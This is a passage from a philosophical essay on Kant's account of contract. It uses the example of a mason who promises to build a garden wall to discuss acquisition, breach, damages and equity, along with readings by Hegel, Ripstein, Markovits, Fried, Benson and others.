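Kant argues that the owner can acquire a right to the mason's work only through a transfer that both of them will, because the other ways of acquiring it fail. If the owner could simply take it, as the first comer might take an unowned field, his choice alone would decide what the mason has to do. If the mason wrongs him, say by breaking his window, the owner may demand only enough to restore what he had. And if the mason publicly renounces his Monday, he gives up a right without giving it to anyone else. Kant defines a contract as the act in which two people, with a united will, transfer something from one to the other. The parties can bargain hard and still have a united will, because that will covers only what they agree to transfer.

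According to §19, a contract involves four acts. The mason offers to build the wall for 3,000, and the owner indicates that this would suit him. Kant regards these two acts as preparation, because an offer cannot become a promise until it is clear that the other person would welcome the thing offered. Then the mason promises to build the wall and the owner accepts his promise, which makes the contract. Since the mason is to be paid, the owner must also promise the money and the mason must accept. Two neighbours can do all this with one sentence and a nod, but distinguishing the acts helps to tell whether they have a contract. An owner who says only that the price sounds reasonable has not accepted anything and is still free to hire another builder.

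Kant then raises a difficulty. What belongs to the mason can pass to the owner only by the will of both men, so both must declare their wills at the same time, but people speak one after the other. If the mason promises at noon and the owner accepts ten seconds later, the mason is free to take back his promise in between, and the owner is free to walk away. Kant thinks that old ceremonies of agreement, such as shaking hands or breaking a straw that both parties hold, show how this difficulty embarrasses people. People use these ceremonies to try to make two successive acts look like one, in his view without success.

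Saying that the mason's promise stays open until he withdraws it assumes part of what Kant wants to explain. During the ten seconds, the mason may be thinking about something else. We treat him as still willing to build the wall because of what he said, whatever is going on in his mind, so this willingness is not a psychological event.

Kant's solution depends on his account of possession. A man who goes abroad still possesses the ladder in his shed, and anyone who takes it without his consent wrongs him. Kant calls this intelligible possession, a relation of right that reason can grasp without reference to where the ladder is or who is holding it. He treats promise and acceptance similarly. Both declarations occur in time, and a contract requires them. But once both have been made, Kant holds, reason disregards the interval between them and represents them as coming from one common will.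 The owner can then possess the mason's promised work even while the mason is asleep and the wall has not been built.

### What the owner acquires, and when

On Saturday the owner acquires the mason's promise, not the wall or the mason. Kant says in §20 that a person who acquires another's promise also acquires an obligation that he can bring to bear on the other's freedom and abilities. This makes the owner richer before the mason has laid a brick. But it is only a *personal right*, a right that a particular person should do something. Kant contrasts it with a *real right*, or right in a thing, which holds against anyone who has the thing.

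Kant insists that the transfer is continuous. If the mason gave up his claim to the work before the owner took it up, the work would briefly belong to nobody, and the owner would acquire it as one acquires an unowned field. So for a moment it must belong to both of them. Kant compares this to a projectile at the top of its path, which we may regard as rising and falling at once.

A buyer who has contracted for a thing owns it only after delivery. Kant illustrates this in §21 with the purchase of a horse. If the buyer leads the horse straight to his own stable, it is his, but if he leaves it with the seller and they arrange nothing further, it still belongs to the seller and the buyer has only a right to have it handed over. Kant thinks that keeping the horse for the buyer requires a special agreement, because nobody can assume that a seller will look after another man's horse at his own risk.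 The buyer proposes this agreement by saying that he will send for the horse. Under it, the seller remains the owner until the agreed date and bears the loss if the horse dies. The seller may regard the buyer as the owner only if the buyer fails to collect the horse by then.

The same rule applies to the mason's pay. Suppose the owner puts 3,000 in an envelope on Saturday and writes the mason's name on it. The mason has a right to payment from the owner, but he does not yet own the notes in the envelope. If a burglar takes them on Sunday, the owner has lost his own money and still owes the mason 3,000. The mason's work needs no separate delivery, since he performs his side by building.

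### The kinds of contract

In §31 Kant sorts contracts by who acquires something. He claims that reason alone yields the main divisions, and he sets aside the many mixed forms that local statutes and customs have added.

| Kind of contract | Who acquires something | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratuitous | One party | Safekeeping, free loan of a thing, gift | A friend lends the owner a ladder |
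| Onerous: exchange | Both parties | Barter, sale, loan of money or goods to be returned in kind | A customer buys a loaf |
| Onerous: letting and hiring | Both parties | Letting a thing, hire of labour, acting on another's behalf | The mason builds the wall |
| Security | Neither, beyond a guarantee | Pledge, surety, personal security | A debtor leaves his watch with a pawnbroker |

"Onerous" here means only that each side takes on a burden. Loans appear under two headings because the borrower of a ladder must return that same ladder, whereas the borrower of money may spend it and return an equal sum. The lying borrower in the *Groundwork* asks for a loan of money. In return, the lender would get only a claim on what the borrower will do later, which the borrower has already decided not to honor.

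Kant's definition of hired labour, "Consent to the use of my Powers by another for a certain Price", bears directly on the formula of humanity. The purpose of such a contract is for one person to use another, and Kant lists it between the letting of things and the appointment of an agent without any sign of unease. He could hardly have done so if he thought it wrong in itself to use someone's abilities for one's own ends.

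Kant also has a theory of the money the mason receives. He says that people can use money only by passing it on, and that it represents the labour with which they pay one another. On this view, the owner's 3,000 stands for work that he or somebody else has already done, so he and the mason indirectly exchange labour for labour. That gives some support to the remark in Kant's lectures that the owner serves the mason in return. But the theory fits an owner who inherited his money less well than one who earned it, and it does not show that 3,000 is the right amount.

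### Independence and possession

In *Force and Freedom* (2009), Arthur Ripstein reads Kant's legal philosophy as a theory of independence. People are independent when they, rather than others, decide what purposes their powers will serve. Ava Thomas Wright quotes Ripstein's description of a system of equal freedom, in which people use their powers, "individually or cooperatively", to set their own purposes. Contract is a cooperative use of those powers. The owner uses the mason's strength and skill to get a wall, but the mason has decided to put them to that use for a purpose of his own. Someone who locked the mason in the garden until he finished would use the same strength and skill to get the same wall, but take that decision away from him.

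In discussing political authority, Ripstein asks how one person can change what others have a right or a duty to do while everyone remains independent of everyone else's choice. The question is hard to answer for a state, which imposes duties on people who never agreed to them, but easier for a contract, because the person who takes on the new duty helps create it.

This is convincing about Saturday, when the mason wants the job. By Monday he may prefer to go fishing, and then he seems to be bound to serve the owner's purpose. A defender of Ripstein can say that committing one's powers in advance is itself a way of setting a purpose. A mason who could never commit himself in advance could work only for people who did not need to know beforehand that he would come. That explains why he would want the ability to bind himself, but not yet how he does it.

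Byrd and Hruschka put more weight on what the owner has acquired. In *Kant on "Why Must I Keep My Promise?"* (2006) they argue that accepting a promise means taking possession of the promisor's choice to perform a future act. A mason who stays away without permission therefore withholds something that belongs to the owner, which they compare to theft. In their later chapter, they trace the possibility of such claims to what Kant calls a permissive law of practical reason. On their reading, this law gives everyone the moral capacity to hold a claim under a contract. A person acquires an actual claim by making a contract, through what Byrd and Hruschka call the parties' "united self-legislating wills".

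Byrd and Hruschka also hold that the owner's right is universal, meaning that it holds against everyone, not just the mason. This is hard to reconcile with §20, where Kant says that a contract gives "only a personal Right" against a particular person. They can reply that only the mason has to build the wall, but everyone must respect the owner's claim that he build it. If a neighbour locks the mason in a cellar to stop him building, he wrongs the mason and, on this reading, the owner too. The reply explains the neighbour's case well, but it brings contract less close to property than the comparison with theft suggests, because the buyer of Kant's horse has no right in the horse itself before delivery. If the seller delivers it to a second buyer, the first has a complaint against the seller but cannot take the horse from the second buyer.

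In §40 of the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel calls Kant's classification of rights confused and rejects the distinction between personal rights and rights in things. Every right belongs to a person, he argues, so calling some rights personal doesn't distinguish them from the others. The right a contract gives is "always a right over a thing", which may be an external object or something of his own that a person can part with. Hegel allows in §67 that a man can part with the use of his abilities for a limited time, so the mason's week of work counts as such a thing. Hegel also disagrees with Kant about delivery. According to §79, the agreement itself makes the seller's property the buyer's, and the seller has to hand over the horse because it is no longer his.

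Hegel thereby avoids Kant's puzzle about possessing another man's choice, since he holds that nobody ever does. His account suits the horse, which already exists and can stand in either man's stable. It suits the mason less well, because his week of work does not exist on Saturday, and when it does exist nobody will be able to separate it from him. Kant's idea of a claim *against* the mason describes the owner's position better and makes it easier to see why hiring a man differs from hiring a cart. Hegel remarks in §80 that his division of contracts into kinds largely agrees with Kant's.

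### Whether the united will explains the obligation

Kant may have only restated his problem. He wanted to know how two declarations, each of which the speaker could have taken back, can leave the mason with a duty he can no longer cancel. He answers that we must think of the declarations as one common will, without regard to time. But we have reason to think of them that way only if the mason's change of mind on Sunday makes no difference, which is what Kant set out to establish.

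Kant also disregards time selectively. He ignores the ten seconds between promise and acceptance once the owner has accepted, but he counts the week between buying the horse and collecting it when deciding who bears the loss if the horse dies. He justifies the difference by saying that the parties agreed to the week, whereas the ten-second gap arose only because they could not speak at the same time. This shows that his view is consistent, but not why the agreement binds.

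Kant denies that anyone can prove that we ought to keep our promises. People ask "Why ought I to keep my Promise?", he writes, and everybody takes it for granted that they ought to. Writers such as the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn tried to prove it, but Kant calls their attempts laborious and futile. He holds that the duty is a categorical imperative, and that proving it further is as impossible as proving by syllogisms that a triangle needs three lines, any two of which are together longer than the third. In Kant's terms, the claim about the lengths is synthetic, meaning that we cannot get it just by analysing the concept of a triangle. He treats it as a postulate of reason that we should disregard space and time when we think about rights, and he tries to explain how a contractual right is conceivable if this postulate holds.

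The complaint is fair if one expects Kant to persuade someone who doubts that promises bind, but he did not attempt that. It has more force against the postulate, because a person may accept that a triangle needs three lines and still wonder why he should follow the decision he made on Saturday rather than the one he makes on Sunday.

Kant says that his argument about contract is "quite akin" to his earlier one about taking possession of things, which has drawn the same objection. *A Kantian Justification of Possession* concedes that Kant appears to assume that possession is legitimate instead of proving it, but still finds a sound argument in his work. That argument applies his principles of Right to the situation of finite rational agents and considers whether we can coherently conceive of everyone acting in a certain way. The paper concludes that Kant justifies limited rights to possess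 and use things but not private property rights.

A similar argument for contracts might begin with the fact that people can seldom exchange everything on the spot. The mason has to buy bricks before he can build, and the owner has to turn other builders away. If everyone could cancel at will, nobody could rely on a promise of future work, and there would be no point in making or accepting one. This is close to Kant's argument that lying promises would defeat themselves if everyone made them. It gives a good reason to make some agreements binding. But it might not establish a right to everything the other party promised, just as the argument about possession does not establish private property.

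### Right and the formula of humanity

The formula of humanity is the obvious place to look for a deeper reason why contracts bind. Whether Kant could use it depends on how the Doctrine of Right relates to the *Groundwork*, which scholars have debated for decades. In *Law and Morality in Kant* (2026), the editors Martin Brecher and Philipp-Alexander Hirsch describe one camp that derives Kant's philosophy of law from the categorical imperative and another that holds that law has independent standing.

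Paul Guyer belongs to the first camp. In *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2024) he points out that Kant defines obligation as the necessity of a free action under a categorical imperative and recognises only one such imperative. Duties of Right are obligations, so they must come from that imperative. The formula of humanity supplies their content, since Right requires people to leave others as free as themselves to set and pursue ends. For Guyer, Right is the part of morality that others may enforce.

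Guyer argues that the categorical imperative requires only that we act in accordance with duty, and that acting from duty gives an action what Kant calls moral worth. He thinks his opponents miss this distinction. They argue that a debtor who pays from fear satisfies the law, but that morality requires acting from duty, so the law must have a source other than the imperative. Guyer's view is less convincing for a grocer who gives every customer the right change but would rob them during a police strike, because on Kleingeld's account the grocer's maxim fails. If she is right, the formula requires more than Guyer allows, and the law enforces only part of it.

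The case for independence starts from the wording of Kant's universal law of Right. As Marcus Willaschek notes in his chapter in Brecher and Hirsch's volume, that law requires us to act *externally* so that our free choices can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law, and it does not mention our maxims. According to Brecher and Hirsch, Ripstein's independence interpretation also appeals to contemporary philosophers because it does not need the metaphysical claims about free will that Kant's moral philosophy depends on. On that interpretation, a judge could accept Kant's account of contract without deciding whether reason gives laws to itself.

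It is hard to say who holds which view. Willaschek asks whether Kant's moral theory is necessary for his theory of Right and whether it is sufficient. He lists Guyer as answering yes to both questions and Allen Wood as answering no to both. Brecher and Hirsch's introduction presents Ripstein as a leading defender of independence, but Willaschek lists him as thinking that the moral theory is necessary but not sufficient. Guyer even counts Ripstein's approach among those closest to his own. According to Guyer, Ripstein regards Right as an extension of the categorical imperative that requires an additional postulate, because people have bodies and share a finite surface on which they can get in each other's way. Guyer thinks these are facts about human life to which Kant applies his principle, so on this point the two seem to disagree mainly about what to call the addition.

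Willaschek has a more substantial disagreement with Guyer. He thinks that Right presupposes Kant's moral idea of universal law but also needs the idea of rights that others may compel us to respect, which does not follow from the categorical imperative. Kant's example of the prosperous man supports this view, since the man acts wrongly by refusing to help, yet nobody may force him to. So even if the formula shows that a mason acts wrongly when he pockets an advance and disappears, we need a further argument to show that the owner may send a bailiff. Guyer would say that morality itself demands enforcement where one person restricts another's freedom. But then he would have to explain why the missing mason restricts the owner's freedom while the prosperous man does not restrict the freedom of the poor. The natural explanation is that the owner already has a right to the mason's work or to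 a refund.

Brecher and Hirsch report the view, which they attribute to Hirsch and J. P. Messina, that law binds us because of the formula's moral requirement not to treat persons as mere means. This is plausible for fraud and force, which Kant's examples in the *Groundwork* cover. But it is hard to see how the requirement could settle who bears the loss when a sold horse dies before the buyer collects it, and much of contract law consists of such questions. The formula may well explain why nobody can acquire the mason's work without his consent, but other considerations may be needed to determine exactly when and how he transfers it.

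Both camps agree that a duty of Right concerns outward conduct, so a contract can be valid and enforceable even if one party acts wrongly in making it. Suppose the owner may lawfully build the garden wall but wants it only because it will make an elderly neighbour miserable. He and the mason have still united their wills, the mason will get his 3,000, and a court would uphold the agreement. But Kant counts malice among the vices opposed to our duties to others (6:458–460). The grocer's sales are also valid, even if, as Kleingeld thinks, he uses his customers merely as means. And Kant denies that a servant whose agreed wage has lost its value can enforce a claim to more.

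The owner's moral fault does not undo the contract either. If he is ashamed by Sunday evening and no longer wants the wall, he has a good reason to ask the mason to release him. But the mason has done nothing wrong and already has the owner's promise.

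## Why breaking a contract may use the other party

Now suppose the mason is the one who wants to get out of the contract. On Saturday he promised to build the garden wall for 3,000, and he meant it. On Sunday another client offers him 5,000 for a job that would take the same days, and on Monday he goes to work for her. The owner, who has paid nothing yet, finds another builder, who charges 3,400.

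Kant's borrower hid from the lender that he never intended to repay, and most readings of the example start from that concealment. The mason hid nothing on Saturday, so if he uses the owner merely as a means, it must be because of what he does on Monday.

### Insincere promises and later refusals

Markovits (2004), in *Contract and Collaboration*, builds a theory of contract on the formula of humanity, but he denies that the mason uses the owner merely as a means. He points out that Kant treats the lying promise as a kind of lie. The same objection would apply to a wrongdoer who falsely denies injuring someone to avoid paying compensation. A person who breaks an honest promise need not have lied. Markovits concludes that she does not turn the other party into her instrument, and so "does not use him as a means at all".

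That seems right about the mason. The owner contributes nothing to the 5,000, and the mason would have earned it just as easily if the two had never met. The owner is in the way, much like the spectator whom the usher pushes aside to reach the child.

By contrast, a borrower who means to repay but decides after a month to keep the money seems, on Kleingeld's account, to use the lender merely as a means. He has told no lie, but he now has the use of the money on terms that the lender never accepted. The same is true of a mason who takes 3,000 in advance, changes his mind and keeps it. Markovits's claim is therefore too broad, because it fits a promisor who keeps nothing of the other party's better than one who keeps the other party's money.

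Markovits himself makes two exceptions. A buyer paying by instalments uses the seller merely as a means if she decides to stop paying but keeps quiet so that he will go on delivering. Her promise was honest when she made it, but it has become a lying promise. Someone who encourages another person to rely on her while it suits her, and then leaves him to bear the costs, also uses him merely as a means. The mason would use the owner in this way if he accepted the better job on Sunday but let the owner spend Monday morning clearing the site, so that he could fall back on the owner's job if the new client changed her mind.

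A promise can also be insincere without being as bad as the borrower's. Suppose that on Saturday the mason privately plans to come only if nothing better turns up. He may well build the wall, but he has not promised honestly, because he lets the owner believe the job is settled. He gets a guaranteed week's work without really guaranteeing that he will do it.

### Abused trust and withheld property

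In *Contract as Promise*, first published in 1981, Fried (2015) gives a broader account of how someone who breaks a contract can use the other party. He traces contract law to what he calls the promise principle, by which people can impose obligations on themselves where none existed before. Someone who makes a promise chooses to invite another person's trust, and if he breaks the promise, he abuses that trust. Fried compares him to a liar and thinks both use another person.

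This explains why the mason's honesty on Saturday does not excuse him on Monday. His honesty gave the owner a good reason to trust him. But it is less clear that letting down someone who trusts you is always a way of using him. The mason benefited from the owner's trust for a day, while it assured him of a job, and then no longer needed it. The word "use" better fits the mason who keeps an advance, because he has something he got through the owner's trust.

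Trust may not be essential to the wrong either. An owner who thinks all masons are unreliable might sign a contract only because he knows he can sue. He still has a complaint if the mason doesn't show up, although the mason has hardly betrayed his trust.

Transfer theories do not depend on what the owner felt. The most developed recent version is Peter Benson's *Justice in Transactions* (2019), which Dagan (2021) reviews at length in *Two Visions of Contract*. Benson holds that a contract is a transfer of ownership that the parties complete when they agree. Performance only puts the promisee in possession of what is already his. Breach therefore resembles conversion, the legal wrong of dealing with someone else's goods as if they were one's own. Kant and Hegel held earlier versions of this theory, but Benson says that his relies only on ideas already implicit in the private law and public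 culture of a liberal society, not on any particular philosophy.

In 1936 the American lawyers Lon Fuller and William Perdue asked why courts, which usually make a wrongdoer repair a loss, also make someone who breaches a contract pay for gains that the other party never had. Benson tries to answer that question. Markovits gives an example in simplified form. Getty Oil agreed to sell itself to Pennzoil for 3.5 billion dollars, although its oil reserves were worth far more, and two days later sold itself to Texaco for a much higher price. Pennzoil had lost nothing by relying on the agreement, but when it sued Texaco for interfering with the contract, a jury awarded it 7.53 billion. On Benson's view, the bargain already belonged to Pennzoil, so it was not asking for a windfall. He therefore rejects the usual term "expectation interest" in favor of "performance interest".

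If the mason's work on Monday already belongs to the owner, the mason might use the owner by taking that work and selling it to somebody else. But Benson says only that the transfer is complete *as between the parties*, and Kant allowed the owner only a personal right against the mason, so the new client has not received stolen goods. Whether the mason uses the owner's property or merely fails to give the owner something he owes depends on how far we take the comparison with conversion, which the comparison itself cannot settle.

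Dagan objects that Benson treats contract as an extended form of barter, in which everything important happens at the moment of agreement. He sees a contract instead as a plan that the parties write together, each for his own purposes, and he wants a theory to take account of people changing their minds between making a promise and performing it. On Benson's theory, the decision is no longer the mason's to make when Monday comes. Dagan thinks this overlooks how the law protects people's future selves by limiting the commitments it will enforce. The objection is fair, but it does not help this mason much, because his future self needs little protection from a commitment to lay bricks for a week.

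### Sharing ends with a competitor

Markovits thinks that breaking an honest promise is wrong because it violates the other half of Kant's formula, the demand to treat people always as ends. He says openly that he is borrowing from Kant and not interpreting him. His argument about promises goes as follows:

1. To avoid using people merely as means, we must not act on principles that they could not accept. To treat them as ends, we must not pursue ends that they cannot share when our actions affect them.
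2. A person can meet the first demand and fail the second. Two people who give up force and fraud may still have opposed purposes and remain enemies.
3. Someone who makes an honest promise adopts an end that the promisee normally has too, and intends not to abandon it unless he releases her. She gives him authority over part of what she will do, and in this way treats his will as an end.
4. If she breaks the promise, she adopts an end that he cannot share, because it conflicts with the one they had in common.
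5. So she fails to treat him as an end, even if she does not use him merely as a means.

Markovits adds that breach leaves the two people "estranged" rather than returning them to being strangers. Strangers may come to share an end at any time, but someone who has broken a promise has closed off that possibility for the promised act. If the owner had released the mason on Sunday, they would only have become strangers again.

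The argument also bears on a question Kant left open, which is how a decision on Saturday can bind the mason on Sunday. Markovits agrees with David Hume that an act of will cannot create an obligation out of nothing. He quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that if a door opens when I say "I hereby open you", my saying so does not prove that it is open. But he thinks we already have an imperfect duty to share ends with other people, which leaves us free to choose with whom and how. When we promise, we make that choice and so turn the imperfect duty into a perfect one. The will's role here is not mysterious, since we need a will precisely to choose how to fulfil an imperfect duty. The argument is weakest in its claim that we have this imperfect duty. Kant's prosperous man ought to adopt some of other people's ends, but showing that he ought to enter into joint projects with them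 takes more argument.

Markovits argues that contracts fit this theory even though the owner wants a low price and the mason a high one. He adapts the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together. On this account, two musicians sing a duet together if each intends to sing it, each intends their more detailed plans to fit together (they must choose the same key), each adjusts to the other as they sing, and both know all this. They need not wish each other well. Bratman imagines two singers who would not help each other through a mistake, because each would rather see the other fail than have the performance succeed.

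Markovits thinks the parties to a contract may be like Bratman's two singers. The mason and the owner have to agree on details such as when the bricks arrive and where the wall turns a corner, and no contract can settle all of these in advance. If the mason runs into trouble, the owner need not pay extra to rescue the job. Each has to avoid being the first to fail. But while the singers may stop whenever they like, the mason and the owner each intend to go on unless the other releases him. Markovits thinks this intention is directed at the other person and not just at the wall. He calls the resulting relation "collaboration", to distinguish it from the fuller cooperation of a marriage or a business partnership.

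This answers the argument against exchange better than showing that some traders are fond of their customers. The form of the agreement gives the mason a say in what the owner does next week, even if the owner cares only about his wall. But the reply does not cover exchanges in which neither party undertakes to do anything later, as when a customer pays for a loaf and takes it away. Markovits accepts that such a sale is not a collaboration, although the parties must still not use each other merely as means. These sales therefore need a different defence, such as both parties' actual consent.

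### Gifts and companies

In English and American law, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the promisee gives or promises something in return, which lawyers call "consideration". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, the modern rule is that consideration must be "bargained for". Yet courts seldom ask whether the bargain was a good one. Fried finds this inconsistent. If courts enforce bad bargains out of respect for people's free arrangements, he asks, why not enforce a freely promised gift?

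Markovits thinks the rule makes sense if the value of a contract lies in its form. Someone who has made a bad bargain has still exchanged authority with the other party. But someone promised a gift by a friend may do nothing except wait for it. Markovits calls this person a "passive promisee". The promisor doesn't have to fit in with the promisee's plans, and there is no collaboration for a court to protect. When the recipient does take part, courts sometimes find a bargain that is not obvious. In 1927 a New York court enforced a promised gift to a college by treating the college's practice of naming things after large donors as part of the terms.

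In *Recent Defenses of Consideration*, Wessman (2008) accepts for the sake of argument that Markovits is right about promises in general, but denies that this justifies requiring consideration. At most, he argues, it shows that bargains deserve enforcement, not that *only* bargains do. Wessman also doubts that there are many passive promisees. In his example, a mother who has promised to pay for her daughter's medical school wants to spend the money on sports cars, and the daughter will presumably object. If objecting is enough to make her active, a rule against passive promisees would exclude only those who never ask a court for help. If it isn't, Markovits has not said what more she must do. Markovits might insist that both parties perform some physical activity, as singers and rowers do, but Wessman replies that people can also do things together without it, such as watching television.

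This objection succeeds against Markovits's explanation of the rule about gifts and also raises a doubt about the main theory. If the mother treats her daughter as an end by keeping her word, as the five-step argument implies, it is hard to see how the daughter could prevent this by doing nothing. The doubt matters less for exchange, since each party to an ordinary contract has something to do.

Leib (2005), in *On Collaboration, Organizations, and Conciliation in the General Theory of Contract*, objects that Markovits's theory covers contracts between individuals but not those between an individual and an organization or between two organizations. Markovits admits this. He says that organizations lack the moral status of persons and that we *should* treat them as mere means. He regards contracts between individuals as the core of the subject. Leib replies that contracts with organizations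 belong to the core too, and that a general theory cannot leave them out.

An owner who breaks a contract with a building company does not use the company merely as a means in any sense that Kant would object to, though he may wrong the people behind it. But if the company breaks the contract and leaves the owner without a wall, the party who loses is a person. Markovits holds that a company's promise expresses no commitment by its staff or shareholders, so on his account nobody has become estranged from the owner. That result is awkward, because people buy a great deal from companies and are just as annoyed when a company fails to turn up as when an individual builder does.

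### The price of the better offer

A court would normally order the mason to pay the owner 400. Such *expectation damages* put the injured party where performance would have put him. *Reliance damages* would put him where he would have been without the contract. Suppose the owner turned away a builder on Saturday who would have charged 3,200. Without the mason's promise, the owner would have paid that price for his wall, so reliance damages are only 200. A third remedy would make the mason hand over everything he gained by breaking his word. The table assumes that the mason's two jobs involve the same work and expense.

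| What happens | Owner's net cost for a wall | Mason's net receipts |
|---|---|---|
| The mason builds the wall | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| He breaks the contract and pays nothing | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| He pays reliance damages of 200 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| He pays expectation damages of 400 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| He hands over his whole gain of 2,000 | 1,400 | 3,000 |

Expectation damages put the owner where the contract would have put him, and leave the mason 1,600 better off than if he had built the wall. Economists call this an *efficient breach*, because the mason gains enough to compensate the owner in full and still come out ahead. The mason owes these damages whether or not he had a good excuse. *Symposium—Contract as Promise at 30* counts this strict liability, and the right to be made better off than before the contract, among the most distinctive and least understood features of contract law.

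Markovits rejects reliance damages because awarding them treats the parties as though they had remained strangers. He argues that by paying 400, the mason gives the owner something the owner values as much as the promised work, and so continues to collaborate with him despite the breach. Leib is not convinced, and suggests that reliance damages may do more to build respectful communities. Fried also favours the 400. He says that enforcing a promise means making the promisor perform or pay the equivalent in money. Markovits repeats the legal scholar Richard Craswell's objection that the value of being able to bind oneself does not single out this amount, since a penalty of 200 or 2,000 would also discourage the mason from staying away.

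It is harder to say who should get the 1,600. Markovits thinks this depends on what the parties agreed. A contract can give such gains to either side, and if it doesn't mention them, courts read it as leaving them with the party who breaks it. The mason may therefore have promised only to build the wall *or* pay what its loss costs the owner. If so, he has kept his promise by paying 400, and Markovits has no objection. Courts treat land differently. If a seller promises a field to one buyer and then sells it to another for more, the first buyer can claim the profit.

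The owner probably did not understand the mason this way, since most homeowners who hear a mason say "I'll start on Monday" take him to mean that he will. Markovits recognises that inexperienced buyers often believe they have a right to performance itself. He thinks the rule may still benefit them, because sellers who can keep the gains from a breach can afford to charge less. But a lower price does not change what the mason said. If he privately meant "build or pay" on Saturday, and knew that the owner heard only "build", he misled the owner about the terms. That brings him closer to Kant's borrower, although the owner loses no money.

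On Benson's theory, the owner has a right to the promised thing "or its value", which the 400 seems to provide. Yet a man who borrows his neighbour's ladder without asking, rents it out at a profit and pays the neighbour the cost of hiring another has still taken the ladder. If the mason's week belonged to the owner, the owner may reasonably ask why he should not have the profit from it. A transfer theorist could answer that the owner acquired only the building of a wall, not other uses of the mason's time. This is plausible, but it makes the mason's breach look more like failing to pay a debt than like theft.

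The 400 also leaves out the owner's chance to bargain. The mason could have telephoned on Sunday and asked what the owner would take to release him. The owner would have gained from any payment above 400, and the mason from any below 2,000. At 1,200, each would have been 800 better off than under the contract. By going elsewhere and paying damages, the mason decides for both of them and keeps the whole gain of 1,600. This is the owner's best complaint, and it would stand even if the mason had offered to pay the 400 in advance. Markovits's theory should support it, unless the contract really did allow the mason to pay instead of building, because Markovits holds that the mason gave the owner authority to decide whether to release him. But it is still not a complaint about being used, because the mason ignored the owner's right to decide and would have been happier if there had been no owner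 with that right.

Shiffrin would not accept that a payment settles the matter. In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise*, she argues that American contract law treats broken promises more leniently than morality does. Morally, the person who breaks a promise should put things right, but the owner cannot legally recover losses he could have avoided by finding another builder himself. Morality also allows us to reproach someone who breaks a promise deliberately, whereas contract law generally forbids punitive damages. Shiffrin holds that decent people must be able to know and accept the law's rules and the reasons for them, not that courts should enforce morality as such. The mason might accept that judges should not punish him because it is not their business to correct his character. But he could hardly accept that he does well to break his word whenever doing so is profitable, and still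 regard his word as binding. Shiffrin fears that a legal culture built on reasons like the second makes it harder for people to stay faithful to their promises.

Bagchi, in *Contract as Exchange*, thinks that theories based on promising misdescribe what people are doing when they trade. People use contracts to get what they need from strangers, at prices that depend mostly on the market, so that they can get on with their own plans, not to form a relationship of trust with the seller. Bagchi therefore judges contract as an institution, by whether it gives everyone access to the market and protects them from losses that would derail their lives. On this view, little has gone wrong if the owner gets his wall for 3,000, whoever builds it. More would have gone wrong if no other builder were available and the delay ruined him.

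Markovits agrees with Bagchi about why people trade, and she is right about that. He claims only that the owner and the mason, by making a contract, entered a relation in which each has authority over the other, not that the owner hired the mason for the sake of community. Her account is more convincing on why a court should treat 400 as enough. But the mason may still have done wrong, since a system of contracts can serve people well over a lifetime even if some of them treat each other badly when they use it. An owner who has lost no money can still object that the mason promised to come and never asked to be released from the promise.

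## What traders owe each other beyond the agreed terms

Most people who make a contract keep it. The mason builds the garden wall, the owner pays him 3,000, and neither lies to the other or threatens him. But the formula of humanity requires us to use a person always "at the same time" as an end, and Kant thinks this takes more than refraining from mistreatment. As Madden (2025) stresses in *Equity in Kantian Morality*, Kant writes at 6:395 that it is not enough to avoid using people merely as means, since someone who avoids this "could still be indifferent to them", and that we also have a duty to make human beings our end. An owner who pays on time but never thinks about the mason again seems to be indifferent in this way.

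### The servant's 20 thalers

In his 1784 lectures on natural right, in a passage that Santori quotes, Kant discussed what an employer owes beyond the agreed wage. A master hires a servant for 20 thalers a year. Prices then rise, and the servant asks for more because he can no longer live on his wage. Kant says that a master who refuses does the servant no wrong, because he is doing what the servant agreed to. But the master does not act *equitably*, because he could have assumed that the servant expected 20 thalers to be enough only while prices stayed fairly low. Kant adds that another word for "equitable" is "ethically just".

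*Kant in the Classroom*, a website about Kant's lectures, cites an estimate from 1782 that a good room in Königsberg cost 8 to 12 thalers a year and meals at an inn about 36. The servant's wage of twenty thalers would not have covered those meals, so he presumably got board and lodging from his master and needed the wage for everything else.

Kant returned to the case in the Doctrine of Right (also translated as *The Science of Right*), where the coins lose value before the servant's year is up. He adds the example of a partner in a trading company whose members have agreed to share profits equally. This partner has done more than the others and lost more as a result, so in equity he can ask for more than an equal share. Kant insists that both men are claiming a right, not appealing to kindness. But the contract does not cover what happened, and a judge cannot rule on "vague or indefinite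 conditions". Kant therefore calls equity a "dumb goddess" whom no court can hear, and thinks a court of equity would be a contradiction. People can bring these claims only before the court of conscience. He makes one exception, for a judge deciding about his own rights, as when the Crown considers compensating people for losses suffered in its service.

Walla (2015), in *When the strictest right is the greatest wrong*, thinks the judge's difficulty is deciding how much the master owes. She finds it implausible that the difficulty is guessing what the parties intended, since anyone can see that the servant would not have accepted the wage if he had foreseen the inflation. Suppose the wage is 20 thalers and prices rise by a quarter, so that it buys what 16 thalers used to. A wage of 25 would restore what the servant expected, and 22½ would split the loss. If the master's income has lost value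 too, even 22½ may be too much. The contract gives the judge no basis for choosing among these figures.

Courts estimate uncertain sums, for example when they award damages, so Kant's argument is more convincing against an exact answer than against any answer at all. Walla also argues that public justice needs standards that judges can apply readily and uniformly. She compares this with Kant's discussion of a stolen horse. The original owner has the better claim in itself, but a court lets an honest buyer keep the horse if he bought it according to the rules of the market, because no buyer could trace every previous sale.

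Madden argues that even where no court will enforce equity, it guides conscience in carrying out positive duties such as beneficence, the duty to promote other people's happiness. He points out that Kant had assigned equity to ethics alone in earlier lectures. Partners who insist on equal shares keep a benefit that the harder-working partner produced, without seriously regarding him as an end. They should estimate a fair adjustment, but not one so generous that they sacrifice their own self-respect.

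This is sensible advice about how to decide, but it makes the servant's claim look too much like a request for help. Suppose the master gives five thalers to an orphanage and nothing to the servant. If the master owed only beneficence, he might have done enough for the year. But the servant can answer that he, not the orphans, agreed to work for 20 thalers. Walla's view that equity is a matter of right explains why this is a good answer.

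### Trade as cooperation

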